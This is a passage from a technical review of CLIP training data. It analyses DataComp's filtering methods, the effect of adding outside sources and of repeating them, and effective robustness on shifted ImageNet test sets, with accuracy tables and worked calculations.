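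How wrong a model's mistakes on ImageNet are, measured by LCA distance, can therefore account for much of CLIP's advantage without a second test set. This avoids the risk of subtracting the effect of LAION's renditions along with the effect of its familiarity. But on ImageNet-V2, LCA distance works much worse than accuracy, and it doesn't identify which training data made the mistakes milder. Shi, Gare and colleagues also leave a theoretical justification to future work. The 75 models offer only indirect evidence for comparing web sources, because the main contrast in the sample is between models trained with language and models trained on ImageNet labels.

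### Shifted sets that are no longer new

Changing the reference doesn't help if some of the models were trained on data similar to the shifted test set. Shi and colleagues list this among their limitations, since it is unclear whether sketches or renditions are still a shift for a model trained on large-scale web data, or as large a shift as they are for an ImageNet model.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted images. Web collections already contain blurred pictures and JPEG compression artefacts, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect exposure to these distortions during training. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on LAION. It was difficult for models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, although the best models matched or outperformed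 the best human observers.

LAION-C's new distortions make it easier to test whether a model can handle something it hasn't encountered. But the distortions are synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural ones. LAION-C therefore can't replace ImageNet-R or ObjectNet in a comparison of web sources. For drawings, the alternative is to keep the shifted test set unchanged and remove drawings from the training data.

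## Filtering one large pool: the DataComp experiments

Differences between sources are hard to interpret partly because each source was cleaned differently. Gadre and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing every training set from the same unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. In the main track of their benchmark, DataComp, participants choose which pairs to keep, and everything else about the training stays fixed. The experiments also compare filtered and unfiltered data from Common Crawl, a comparison Nguyen and colleagues had suggested to explain LAION's results.

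### The pool, the budget and the tests

To build the pool, Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion pairs of image addresses and alt-text from Common Crawl's snapshots for 2014 to 2022. They tried to download 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They then used software to remove toxic captions and sexually explicit images, about 19% of the pairs, and near-copies of images in the test sets, about 3%. The pool is a random sample of the rest. It is unfiltered in the sense that nobody had selected pairs for their value in training, so a photograph of a bicycle may have only a camera's file name as its caption.

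Removing copies of test images from the pool matters because some filters select pictures similar to ImageNet's, and could otherwise select many of the test images for training. The detection software found about 80% of the copies on a separate benchmark, so some test images probably remain in the pool.

DataComp has four scales, so that groups with little computing power can take part. The smaller pools are random subsets of the larger ones.

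| Scale | Image encoder | Pairs in the pool | Samples seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ViT-B/32 | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| Medium | ViT-B/32 | 128 million | 128 million |
| Large | ViT-B/16 | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Xlarge | ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion | 12.8 billion |

The encoders are Vision Transformers. In their names, B (base) or L (large) indicates the size of the network, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. A training run takes about 4 hours on one GPU at the small scale and 81 hours on 512 GPUs at the xlarge scale.

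Since the number of samples seen equals the size of the pool, training on the whole pool takes a single pass. A participant who keeps a quarter of the pairs trains on each of them four times, using the same amount of compute. Filtering therefore reduces variety in exchange for quality, and it improves the model only if repeating the selected pairs is more useful than seeing the rejected ones once.

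Gadre and colleagues evaluate each model on 38 zero-shot tests, which range from classifying satellite images and traffic signs to matching pictures with captions. Six of the tests are shifted versions of ImageNet. These are the usual five and ImageNet-O, which has 2,000 images in 200 classes, and they report the average over all six. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (Cherti, 2023) averaged only the usual five, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. DataComp's rules forbid using test images in a filter but allow using ImageNet's class names and training images.

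### How the filters choose pairs

The basic filter uses rules that need no neural network for images. It keeps a pair if a language detector classifies the caption as English, the caption has more than two words and more than five characters, the image's shorter side exceeds 200 pixels, and the longer side is less than three times the shorter. About 23% of the pool passes.

Text matching selects image-text pairs by their captions alone. It keeps a pair if the caption is in English and the most likely WordNet meaning of at least one word is a class in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images. This filter keeps about a quarter of the pool.

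The CLIP-score filter keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Gadre and colleagues tried OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 as scorers, with many thresholds. Keeping the top 30% worked best in most cases. At the large scale, with ViT-L/14 as the scorer, ImageNet accuracy was 52.8% with the top 10% of pairs, 57.8% with the top 30% and 54.8% with the top 50%. They also applied the filtering rule from LAION-2B, a later LAION dataset. This rule keeps pairs with an English caption and a ViT-B/32 score above 0.28.

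Image clustering selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's training images:

1. Discard captions that are not in English or are very short.
2. Compute an embedding for every remaining image with OpenAI's ViT-L/14.
3. Divide the embeddings into 100,000 clusters, each with a centre.
4. Find the nearest centre for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, and mark that cluster.
5. Keep every pair whose image belongs to a marked cluster.

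Let c₁, …, c_K be the centres, and let I(v) be the index of the centre with the largest inner product with an embedding v. If f₁, …, f_N are the embeddings of the ImageNet images, the marked clusters are S = {I(f₁), …, I(f_N)}. The filter keeps pool image j, with embedding e_j, when I(e_j) is in S. One ImageNet image is enough to mark a cluster, however many pool images it contains. Captions have no influence after the first step, so an image can pass even if its caption doesn't describe it.

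CLIP score has the opposite weakness, because a pair can score well even when its image shows nothing useful. The combined filter therefore keeps only pairs that pass the image-clustering filter and rank in the top 30% by ViT-L/14 CLIP score, which leaves about 11% of the pool.

### Accuracy after filtering

The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on its six shifted versions. The CLIP-score rows use the ViT-L/14 as scorer.

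| Scale | Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| Large | Basic rules | 298 million | 51.6% | 42.3% |
| Large | LAION-2B's rule | 130 million | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| Large | Text matching | 317 million | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| Large | Image clustering | 293 million | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| Large | CLIP score, top 30% | 384 million | 57.8% | 47.4% |
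| Large | Combined | 140 million | 63.1% | 50.8% |
| Xlarge | None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Xlarge | LAION-2B's rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| Xlarge | CLIP score, top 30% | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% |
| Xlarge | Combined | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% |

Every filter improved both figures. The combined filter did best at both scales, raising shifted accuracy by 13 points at the large scale and 6.7 at the xlarge scale. The gain in ImageNet accuracy was also only about half as large at the xlarge scale when measured in logits, so the limited room for percentages to rise near the top doesn't fully explain the smaller gain.

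Image clustering and text matching kept similar numbers of pairs, but clustering gave results 1.1 points higher on ImageNet and 1.1 points lower on the shifted sets. Choosing between them on ImageNet alone would therefore have meant picking the filter that does worse under shift.

The best filter also depends on the scale. At the small scale, the combined filter left only 1.4 million pairs and reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 5.1% for CLIP score alone. Still, the order of the filters was fairly stable. The rank correlation of ImageNet accuracies was between 0.81 and 0.90 for each pair of the three smaller scales. Doubling the batch size or replacing the Vision Transformer with a convolutional network at the medium scale also changed the order very little.

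Gadre and colleagues released the output of the combined filter at the xlarge scale as a dataset called DataComp-1B. A model trained on it was 3.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's original CLIP and 6.1 points more accurate than a model trained on LAION-2B, when all three used the same encoder and amount of computation. The DataComp-1B model also outperformed larger models trained on LAION-2B with several times as much computation.

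The advantage over LAION-2B seems to come from the filter, not the new pool. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION-2B's filtering rule to their own pool at the large scale, the resulting model scored 55.3% on ImageNet. A model trained on the same number of pairs from LAION-2B scored 55.7%.

### Movement along the trend

All these filters raise accuracy on ImageNet as well as on shifted images, so higher accuracy on shifted images doesn't by itself show more effective robustness. Gadre and colleagues plotted the two accuracies for their models and for the ImageNet classifiers that Taori and colleagues had tested. The CLIP models follow a single trend above the classifiers' trend, whichever filter produced their data. This agrees with *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), in which every CLIP model had more effective robustness on natural shifts than standard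 ImageNet models. CLIP also had better relative robustness on each of those shifts except ImageNet-V2. Both comparisons use ImageNet as the only reference, so the objection by Shi and colleagues applies to them.

Comparing filters with one another is less vulnerable to that objection, because all the data comes from one pool. Gadre and colleagues don't report effective robustness for each filter, but their averages are sufficient for a rough calculation. The two models trained without a filter, at the large and xlarge scales, define a line on the logit scale:

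logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.85 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.36

For the CLIP-score filter at the large scale, ImageNet accuracy was 57.8%, a logit of about 0.315. The line predicts a logit of −0.09 under distribution shift, or 47.7% accuracy, and the model scored 47.4%. The same calculation for the other filters gives the following results.

| Filter | Predicted, large | Difference, large | Predicted, xlarge | Difference, xlarge |
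|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 42.5% | −0.2 | – | – |
| LAION-2B's rule | 45.6% | −0.3 | 64.5% | −0.8 |
| Text matching | 46.2% | +0.3 | – | – |
| Image clustering | 47.2% | −1.8 | – | – |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 47.7% | −0.3 | 65.4% | +0.1 |
| Combined | 52.4% | −1.6 | 68.5% | −0.6 |

The filters mostly moved models along the trend line. At the large scale, the combined filter raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 13 points, compared with the 14.6 points expected from its ImageNet improvement alone. No result in the table is clearly above the line. These departures from the line are much smaller than the gap of about 11 points that Shi and colleagues measured between LAION and ImageNet models using a single reference, although their average covered only four shifted sets.

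Most of the differences are also too small to interpret. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports the results of retraining on several published selections from the medium pool. The researchers could download only 119 million of the pool's 128 million pairs, and the accuracies they measured differed from the published ones by up to about a point. For one selection, ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.4 points while average shifted accuracy rose by 0.5. A filter that lies half a point above or below the line may therefore have no real effect on robustness. The two largest shortfalls, 1.8 points for image clustering and 1.6 for the combined filter at the large scale, are harder to attribute to this variation.

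LAION-2B's CLIP filtering rule raised ImageNet accuracy by more than 9 points at the large scale but did not raise effective robustness. LAION's advantage on some shifted sets therefore probably came from Common Crawl's images and not from the CLIP filter.

The choice of scorer may have a small effect on robustness. At the large scale, keeping the top 30% gave the same ImageNet accuracy with either of OpenAI's models as scorer, but shifted accuracy was 46.6% with the ViT-B/32 and 47.4% with the ViT-L/14. At the xlarge scale, ImageNet accuracy was 76.4% with both, and shifted accuracy was 64.0% and 65.5% respectively. The linear model of Nguyen and colleagues predicts a difference in this direction, since the ViT-L/14 is more robust for its accuracy than the ViT-B/32. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the ViT-L/14 had no such advantage at the medium scale.

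### Testing the baseline

A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so its error can't be estimated from those points. There is some reason to expect models trained on different amounts of the same data to fall on one line. Tu and colleagues, for example, found that CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs followed the same trend when grouped by visual factors. But the two unfiltered DataComp models also have different encoders, and this difference matters.

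Gadre and colleagues trained three encoders on DataComp-1B with the same number of samples. Relative to the line above, the ViT-B/32 falls 3.0 points short, the ViT-B/16 1.6 points and the ViT-L/14 0.6 points. Changing the encoder therefore affects effective robustness more than any filter in the table does, so a fair comparison between datasets requires the same encoder. With the encoder held fixed, neither DataComp-1B nor OpenAI's private data consistently gives more effective robustness. DataComp-1B gives about one point more with the ViT-B/32, slightly less with the ViT-B/16 and one point less with the ViT-L/14.

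The medium scale allows a calculation without this problem. Gadre and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on the unfiltered medium pool for ten times the usual number of steps, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 37.0% and average shifted accuracy from 15.2% to 30.4%. Both unfiltered models use the same encoder and dataset, and the models trained on filtered data fall between them, so no extrapolation is needed. The line through the two unfiltered models has a slope of 0.88. The models trained on data filtered by CLIP score and by text matching are within 0.2 points of this line, while the image clustering model is 1.1 points below it and the combined filter model is 0.7 points below. The pattern is the same as at the large scale, but the shortfalls are smaller.

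Another possible baseline at the large scale is a line fitted to ViT-B/16 models trained on random subsets of the pool. Its slope is about 0.90, and every filter in the table falls 0.5 to 3 points below it. The line depends heavily on one weak model trained on 1% of the pool, so the exact shortfalls are unreliable, but image clustering and the combined filter again do worst.

Averaging over six test sets causes a different problem, because the sharp bend in ImageNet-A scores could make the average follow a curve instead of a straight line. A straight line between two distant models could then run above the curve in the middle, where the filtered large-scale models lie. This might explain some of the combined filter's shortfall. It can't explain why the image-clustering model scores 2 points lower than the CLIP-score model on the shifted sets but only 0.6 points lower on ImageNet, because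 both models lie on the same part of any such curve.

*Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports separate scores for two models of different sizes, both trained on LAION-2B, so the influence of ImageNet-A is easy to see.

| Test set | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 80.1% | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.8% | 73.6% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.3% | 92.1% | 2.8 |
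| ImageNet-Sketch | 66.6% | 68.9% | 2.3 |
| ObjectNet | 69.7% | 73.0% | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 59.2% | 69.3% | 10.1 |

The average accuracy over the five shifted sets rises by 4.3 points, and nearly half of that comes from ImageNet-A. The average gain on the other four is 2.8 points. The average can also hide losses on individual sets. For example, filtering out drawings might lower accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and raise it on ObjectNet, with little change in the average.

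Gadre and colleagues publish only the six-set average for each filter, so we can't rule this out from their tables. But some of their trained models are public. A GitHub discussion, *datasets for pretrained models*, lists models from DataComp's medium and xlarge scales, including one trained on a CLIP-filtered selection. Anyone with the test sets could compute each model's score on each set, which would be much better evidence about robustness than the averages.

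### The pull towards ImageNet

Image clustering falls below the line, probably because it brings the training data closer to the reference test set. It selects images near ImageNet's training images, which come from the same collection as the test images. This raises accuracy on the reference test more than on the shifted sets, so the model's accuracy there is lower than the line predicts. Shi and colleagues described the same mismatch in the opposite direction.

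A set of less successful experiments at the medium scale provides a test of this explanation. Instead of keeping or discarding whole clusters, Gadre and colleagues drew pairs at random, choosing cluster i with probability

s_i^α / Σⱼ s_j^α

where s_i is the number of ImageNet images assigned to the cluster. They then picked a pair from that cluster, rejecting any pair already drawn 100 times. With α = 0, differences in the number of ImageNet images have no influence. As α grows, the training data concentrates on the clusters where ImageNet has the most images. The last column compares each result with the medium-scale line for the unfiltered pool.

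| Selection | ImageNet | Shifted average | Difference from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, α = 0 | 17.0% | 15.0% | +0.3 |
| Sampling, α = 0.2 | 24.9% | 19.3% | −1.6 |
| Sampling, α = 0.5 | 26.9% | 19.6% | −2.8 |
| Sampling, α = 1 | 20.7% | 14.5% | −3.1 |
| Sampling, α = 2 | 11.8% | 8.2% | −2.4 |
| Image clustering | 26.8% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Text matching | 25.5% | 21.5% | +0.1 |

The shortfall grows as sampling favours ImageNet more strongly. It appears to shrink at α = 2 only because accuracy is so low there, and on the logit scale that model is the furthest below the line. Some comparisons show the problem without using the line. Sampling with α = 0.5 was 1.4 points more accurate than text matching on ImageNet but 1.9 points less accurate on the shifted sets.

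A high α also means more repetition, but repetition doesn't seem to explain the lower robustness. A model trained for ten passes over a random tenth of the medium pool scored 10.7% on ImageNet and 9.5% on the shifted sets, almost exactly on the line. The α = 2 model scored higher on ImageNet but lower on the shifted sets.

The contrast between text matching and image clustering fits Shirali and Hardt's argument that choosing images by their appearance favours typical examples of a class. A caption that mentions a teapot can accompany a drawing, a toy or a badly lit photograph, whereas a cluster around ImageNet's teapots is more likely to contain photographs that look like ImageNet's. Text matching used the broader ImageNet-21K, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because matching captions against only the usual 1,000 classes didn't produce a shortfall either. At the large scale,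 that filter kept just 43 million pairs, and the model trained on them scored 41.9% on ImageNet and 35.5% on the shifted sets, 0.9 points above the line.

For images, the breadth of the target seems to matter. When Gadre and colleagues marked clusters with ImageNet-21K's images instead of the usual 1.2 million images, the shortfall fell from 1.8 points to 0.1 at the large scale and from 1.1 to 0.2 at the medium scale. The broader target also made the filter less selective, and ImageNet accuracy at the large scale dropped from 57.2% to 52.7%.

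Part of the effect may come from losing drawings, which are rare in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model only on LAION's photographs and another on renditions. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the photograph-trained model's effective robustness was much closer to that of an ImageNet model. Image clustering is unlikely to remove all drawings, because a single rendition in ImageNet is enough to keep a cluster. Sampling in proportion to ImageNet's images would leave far fewer drawings, which may be why it did more damage than clustering. Separate scores on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet would help to test this.

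But selecting for ImageNet doesn't always reduce effective robustness. At the xlarge scale, Gadre and colleagues also took the English-captioned pairs in the clusters selected using ImageNet and kept the 400 million with the highest CLIP scores, to match the size of OpenAI's dataset. The model trained on them scored 76.3% on ImageNet and 65.7% on the shifted sets, which is 0.4 points above the two-point line, the same as OpenAI's model with the same encoder. Strict selection by CLIP score may have offset the effect of selecting for ImageNet, or that effect may matter less when the pool is ten times larger.

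## Adding outside sources to a filtered pool

DataComp's second track, Bring Your Own Data, lets participants add outside data as long as it contains no test images. Gadre and colleagues used it to train models on five of the six web sources, alone and together, and then to add those sources to their filtered pool. As in the filtering track, the training budget was fixed, so models saw each example in a larger dataset fewer times. With a small training budget, mixing the sources did not beat the best single source, but with a budget ten times larger, it did so by a wide margin.

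### The same sources at two budgets

Each pair of numbers gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy on the six shifted sets. The last two columns are for the larger budget. The final column compares shifted accuracy with the medium-scale line for the unfiltered pool, which uses the same encoder.

| Training data | 12.8 million seen | 128 million seen | Passes over the data | Difference from the line |
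|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M | 9.9% / 8.0% | 24.5% / 18.9% | 12.8 | −1.7 |
| LAION sample | 8.3% / 7.6% | 27.0% / 21.5% | 8.5 | −1.0 |
| RedCaps | 7.6% / 6.6% | 23.7% / 16.6% | 11.6 | −3.4 |
| Shutterstock | 8.3% / 7.0% | 22.9% / 19.1% | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| YFCC | 7.1% / 4.6% | 23.2% / 13.7% | 8.5 | −5.9 |
| CC-12M, LAION and RedCaps | 9.7% / 8.4% | 37.6% / 28.7% | 3.6 | −2.2 |
| All five | 9.3% / 7.6% | 37.1% / 28.5% | 1.9 | −2.0 |

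At the smaller budget, the model makes about one pass over a single source, so it sees almost no repeated examples. The five-source mixture did better than the average of its sources but slightly worse than CC-12M. At the larger budget, the mixture beat the best single source, LAION, by 10.1 points on ImageNet and 7.0 on the shifted sets.

The likely cause is that a model trained on one source had to go over the same pairs about ten times, so mixing both changed the composition of the data and supplied new examples. Random subsets of the unfiltered pool show the effect of new examples alone. With 128 million samples seen, 12.8 million distinct pairs gave 10.7% on ImageNet, 64 million gave 17.1% and 128 million gave 17.6%. On the logit scale, accuracy rose by 0.54 when the number of passes fell from ten to two, and by 0.47 when the training data went from LAION alone to all five sources. Fewer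 repeats could therefore account for the whole gain. This comparison probably overstates the effect of repetition somewhat, because many pairs in the unfiltered pool are useless and a small subset has few good examples to repeat.

Gadre and colleagues also trained a model on all 106 million Shutterstock pairs, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 22.9% to 31.3% and accuracy under distribution shift from 19.1% to 25.4%. A model can thus gain nearly as much from more data from one source as from mixing five.

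*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) models this cost in CLIP training by assuming that a pair's usefulness decays exponentially each time the model sees it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a simple version for language models, in which the k-th pass over n examples is worth n · δ^(k−1) new ones, with δ below one. In total, k passes are worth

n · (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ)

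If δ is 0.7, 128 million samples from a source of 15 million pairs count as about 48 million new pairs, while the same number from the combined 66 million count as about 109 million. With only 12.8 million samples, neither dataset repeats anything, so only composition can make a difference. The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it implies that extra passes never do harm, whereas in the language-model experiments the loss eventually rose when a small dataset was repeated too often.

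### Accuracy and dilution in one experiment

The gain from mixing at the larger budget is consistent with dilution. The five-source mixture has an effective robustness of −2.0 points, between Shutterstock's −0.2 and YFCC's −5.9 and close to the size-weighted average of the five sources, −2.4. Although its effective robustness is lower than that of Shutterstock or LAION, it scores 9.4 points more than Shutterstock and 7.0 more than LAION on the shifted test sets, because its accuracy on the unshifted test set is much higher.

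Absolute accuracy, accuracy at a fixed training budget and effective robustness can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same mixture. Users of the finished model care about its absolute accuracy on shifted images, but that also depends on how much training the model received. When Nguyen and colleagues combined all their YFCC and LAION pairs, the usual 16 passes would have meant training on 480 million samples instead of 240 million. Comparing accuracy at a fixed budget removes the advantage of extra training but lets the number of repeats vary. Effective robustness is largely unaffected by the amount of training or the number of repeats, but it doesn't show which model is more accurate.

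### Adding small sources and repeating them

At the large scale, the pool filtered by CLIP score has 384 million pairs, and the five outside sources add about 66 million. Gadre and colleagues also "upsampled" the outside data by including several copies of it. The table gives the estimated share of training that these copies took up. Its last column is based on the line through the unfiltered large and xlarge models.

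| Copies of the outside data | Share of training samples | Times the model sees each outside pair | ImageNet | Shifted average | Difference from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 57.8% | 47.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 15% | 2.8 | 60.2% | 49.8% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 26% | 5.0 | 61.3% | 50.7% | −0.1 |
| 4 | 41% | 7.9 | 61.5% | 51.4% | +0.4 |
| 6 | 51% | 9.8 | 62.0% | 51.9% | +0.5 |
| 8 | 58% | 11.2 | 62.4% | 52.0% | +0.2 |
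| 10 | 63% | 12.3 | 62.1% | 52.0% | +0.5 |

New examples explain little of this gain. Adding one copy of the outside pairs only reduces the number of passes over the pool from 3.3 to 2.8, and doubling a random subset of the unfiltered pool from 320 million to 640 million pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Further copies add no new pairs, yet going from one copy to eight raised both accuracies by another 2.2 points. The outside pairs must therefore have been more useful than the pool's own pairs, even after several repeats. Adding them mostly moved the model along the trend, with little change in effective robustness.

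Some of the gain could come from test images in the outside sources. Gadre and colleagues removed near-copies of test images from the pool but not from the outside sources. YFCC comes from Flickr, like many ImageNet pictures, so some overlap is plausible. The improvement also didn't extend to every task. On tests of matching images with captions, the average score fell from 46.6% with the pool alone to 44.3% with eight copies of the outside data added.

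A selection that left out LAION and used only Shutterstock's 58 million photographs did better on ImageNet and worse under shift. With six copies of the photographs, it reached 63.5% on ImageNet but 51.5% on the shifted sets, 1.3 points below the line.

Extreme repetition can severely harm contrastive training. In another experiment, Gadre and colleagues gave every detected object class an equal share of the medium-scale data by repeating pairs from rare classes many times. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 17.6% to 3.8%. They suspect that copies of the same pair often landed in one batch, where the loss treats each copy's caption as a wrong match for the other copies' images. This is a much smaller problem with eight copies of 66 million pairs, because only about one in seven batches of 8,192 would contain two copies of the same pair.

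*Filter Like You Test* uses a gentler penalty that makes the sampler less likely to draw the same pair again. At the medium scale, ImageNet accuracy was highest with 25.7 million distinct pairs, each seen about five times. Using more distinct pairs improved the average over all tasks but lowered ImageNet accuracy, so the best amount of repetition depends on the test.

### Adding sources larger than the pool

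Three of the outside datasets were larger than the filtered pool. COYO has 700 million pairs from Common Crawl. LAION-A has 900 million pairs from LAION-2B, selected for attractive images, and LAION-COCO has 600 million LAION images with synthetic captions. Gadre and colleagues trained models on each dataset alone and combined with the filtered pool.

| Training data, large scale | ImageNet | Shifted average | Difference from the line |
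|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pool | 57.8% | 47.4% | −0.3 |
| COYO | 54.7% | 45.6% | +0.5 |
| LAION-A | 61.1% | 47.4% | −3.2 |
| LAION-COCO | 35.5% | 35.1% | +5.5 |
| Filtered pool and COYO | 56.1% | 47.2% | +1.0 |
| Filtered pool and LAION-A | 60.7% | 48.0% | −2.3 |
| Filtered pool and LAION-COCO | 52.2% | 45.7% | +2.7 |

LAION-COCO has by far the highest effective robustness but was the worst addition. Adding it raised the pool's effective robustness by 3 points but lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Adding LAION-A raised both accuracies but reduced effective robustness by 2 points. A developer who chose additions by effective robustness would therefore have picked the wrong source at this budget. Each mixture's effective robustness lies between that of the pool and that of the added source, as dilution predicts.

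LAION-COCO also shows that adding new examples doesn't guarantee a gain. Including it reduced the number of passes over the data from 3.3 to 1.3, but it took up about 60% of the training samples and displaced more useful pairs. COYO had a similar but smaller effect on ImageNet accuracy and almost no effect on accuracy under distribution shift.

A developer can filter an outside source before adding it. *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023) describes an entry that, to account for the fixed budget, used only the top 30% of CC-12M by CLIP score at the small scale and the top 50% at the medium scale. The entry also included training images from eight of the benchmark's tasks, such as recognising digits and traffic signs. The track's rules allow this, but it makes improvement on those tasks weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar images.

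### Ten times more training

At the xlarge scale, training on the filtered pool alone gave 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 65.5% on the shifted sets. Adding CC-12M, RedCaps, YFCC and Shutterstock's photographs raised these to 76.6% and 66.0%, and adding six copies of each source raised them to 77.6% and 67.1%. Measured in logits, the gain in ImageNet accuracy from six copies was less than a third of the gain at the large scale.

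The outside sources stayed the same size as the pool grew, so six copies of them made up a smaller share of the training samples at the xlarge scale than at the large scale. The four sources have about 94 million pairs in total, by the sizes that Gadre and colleagues list. At the large scale, six copies made up 60% of the training samples, and the model saw each pair about 8 times. At the xlarge scale, they made up only 13%, although the model saw each pair about 17 times. Using eighteen copies at the xlarge scale raised the share to 31% and the views of each pair to about 42, and both accuracies fell by roughly half a point. Reaching 60% at that scale would take about 80 views of each pair.

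At this scale, the combined filter, which used only the pool, scored 1.6 points higher on ImageNet and 0.8 points higher on the shifted sets than the best mixture with outside data. At the large scale, the mixture with eight copies of five sources had done better under shift. Gadre and colleagues report no run that adds outside sources to the combined filter's output, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

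Strict filters also leave less data, so longer training repeats examples more often unless the pool grows too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, for language models, using no filter can be best. DataComp avoids much of this repetition by enlarging the pool as the training budget grows, which a developer with a fixed collection can't do.

### Separating repetition from composition

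A dataset builder needs to measure accuracy on the relevant shifted tests at the budget planned for the final model, with each source at its actual size. Adding a new source is worthwhile if training on its pairs for the first time helps more than repeating pairs from the best source. There was little reason to add sources at 12.8 million samples, when the best source had hardly been used up, but a strong reason at 128 million. Similarly, the double-size mixture in the linear model beat the better source only when data was scarce.

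Finding out whether variety itself helps requires a different experiment, with equal numbers of distinct pairs and equal numbers of passes. The mixtures of 15 million pairs that Nguyen and colleagues trained already meet this condition, so repetition can't explain the dilution they found. For DataComp's medium scale, one additional model would separate the two effects:

1. LAION, 15 million pairs, 8.5 passes (already trained).
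2. LAION, 66 million pairs, 1.9 passes (missing).
3. Five sources, 66 million pairs, 1.9 passes (already trained).

Comparing the two LAION models would show how much new examples help, and comparing the two larger datasets would show the effect of composition. LAION-2B has more than enough pairs for the missing training run.

Small trial runs need a similar control. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested one on language models. They mixed WikiText, a set of selected Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens (pieces of words), with a much larger web crawl. For a run of 3.74 billion tokens, their largest model did best with 15% WikiText. Trial runs one-sixteenth as long pointed to using WikiText alone, because such a short run repeats it only about twice. They then shrank the datasets by the same factor as the training run. If T is the length of the full run,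 h the share of the small source, n its size and S the reduction factor, the number of repeats stays the same:

(T/S) · h / (n/S) = T · h / n

The trial runs then came within 10 percentage points of the best share. The equivalent for DataComp's large scale would be to cut both the filtered pool and the outside sources to a random tenth and train on 128 million samples. Cutting only the filtered pool would raise the outside sources' share of a one-copy mixture from 15% to 63%.

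The method has limits that matter for CLIP. Zhou and colleagues measured only how well models predicted text from the small, high-quality sources, and their smallest model gave better forecasts without the control. The same amount of repetition can also do more harm at one scale than at another. In DataComp, making ten passes over a random tenth of the unfiltered pool instead of one pass over all of it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points at the medium scale but only 3.3 at the large scale, where a tenth of the pool still contained 128 million pairs. A small trial could therefore make repeating a good source look more harmful than it would be in the full run.

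## Photographs, drawings and what a source must contain

Repetition explains part of a source's effect on accuracy, and the rest depends on what its pictures show. To study the content, Gadre and colleagues divided Shutterstock by type of picture. Its 106 million pairs include 58 million photographs, and the others are illustrations and vector drawings (computer graphics made of lines and flat areas of colour). They trained one model on each type and another on all of them, with 128 million samples seen each time. The last column compares shifted accuracy with the medium-scale line for the unfiltered pool.

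| Shutterstock pictures | ImageNet | Shifted average | Difference from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 34.2% | 20.9% | −7.3 |
| Illustrations | 5.3% | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Vector drawings | 7.2% | 15.1% | +8.3 |
| All three | 31.3% | 25.4% | −0.5 |

Training on the full set instead of photographs alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.9 points and raised it on the shifted sets by 4.5 points. The model trained on vector drawings recognised ImageNet's photographs poorly, but it was twice as accurate on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. The smaller number of classes in some of those sets doesn't fully explain this, since the model trained on photographs scored 13 points lower on the shifted sets than on ImageNet.

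The full Shutterstock set's effective robustness lies between that of its photographs and that of its drawings, so dilution also occurs within a single source. The most robust part of Shutterstock is far from the most accurate. The values for the drawings are rough because the models trained on them are much weaker than the two that define the line.

With ten times more training, including drawings no longer lowered accuracy on ImageNet. The photograph model reached 48.5% on ImageNet and 30.4% on the shifted sets, and the full-set model reached 50.0% and 41.2%. By then the photograph model had trained on each picture about 22 times and the full-set model about 12 times, so the drawings also reduced repetition. The published result for illustrations at this training budget, 33.7% and 20.3%, is hard to believe and may be an error in the table. The ImageNet accuracy is six times the earlier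 figure for illustrations, while the accuracy for vector drawings less than doubled.

The six-set average doesn't show whether the drawings helped only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets that consist of renditions. Two experiments with LAION have separate results for the sets.

### Removing close matches to the test images

A web-trained model might do well on sketches because its training data contains the test sketches or very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-copies of 1,553 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 images in LAION-400M, compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on sketches that resembled LAION images, with accuracy ranging from about 35% for the sketches with the least similar matches up to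 69% for those with duplicates.

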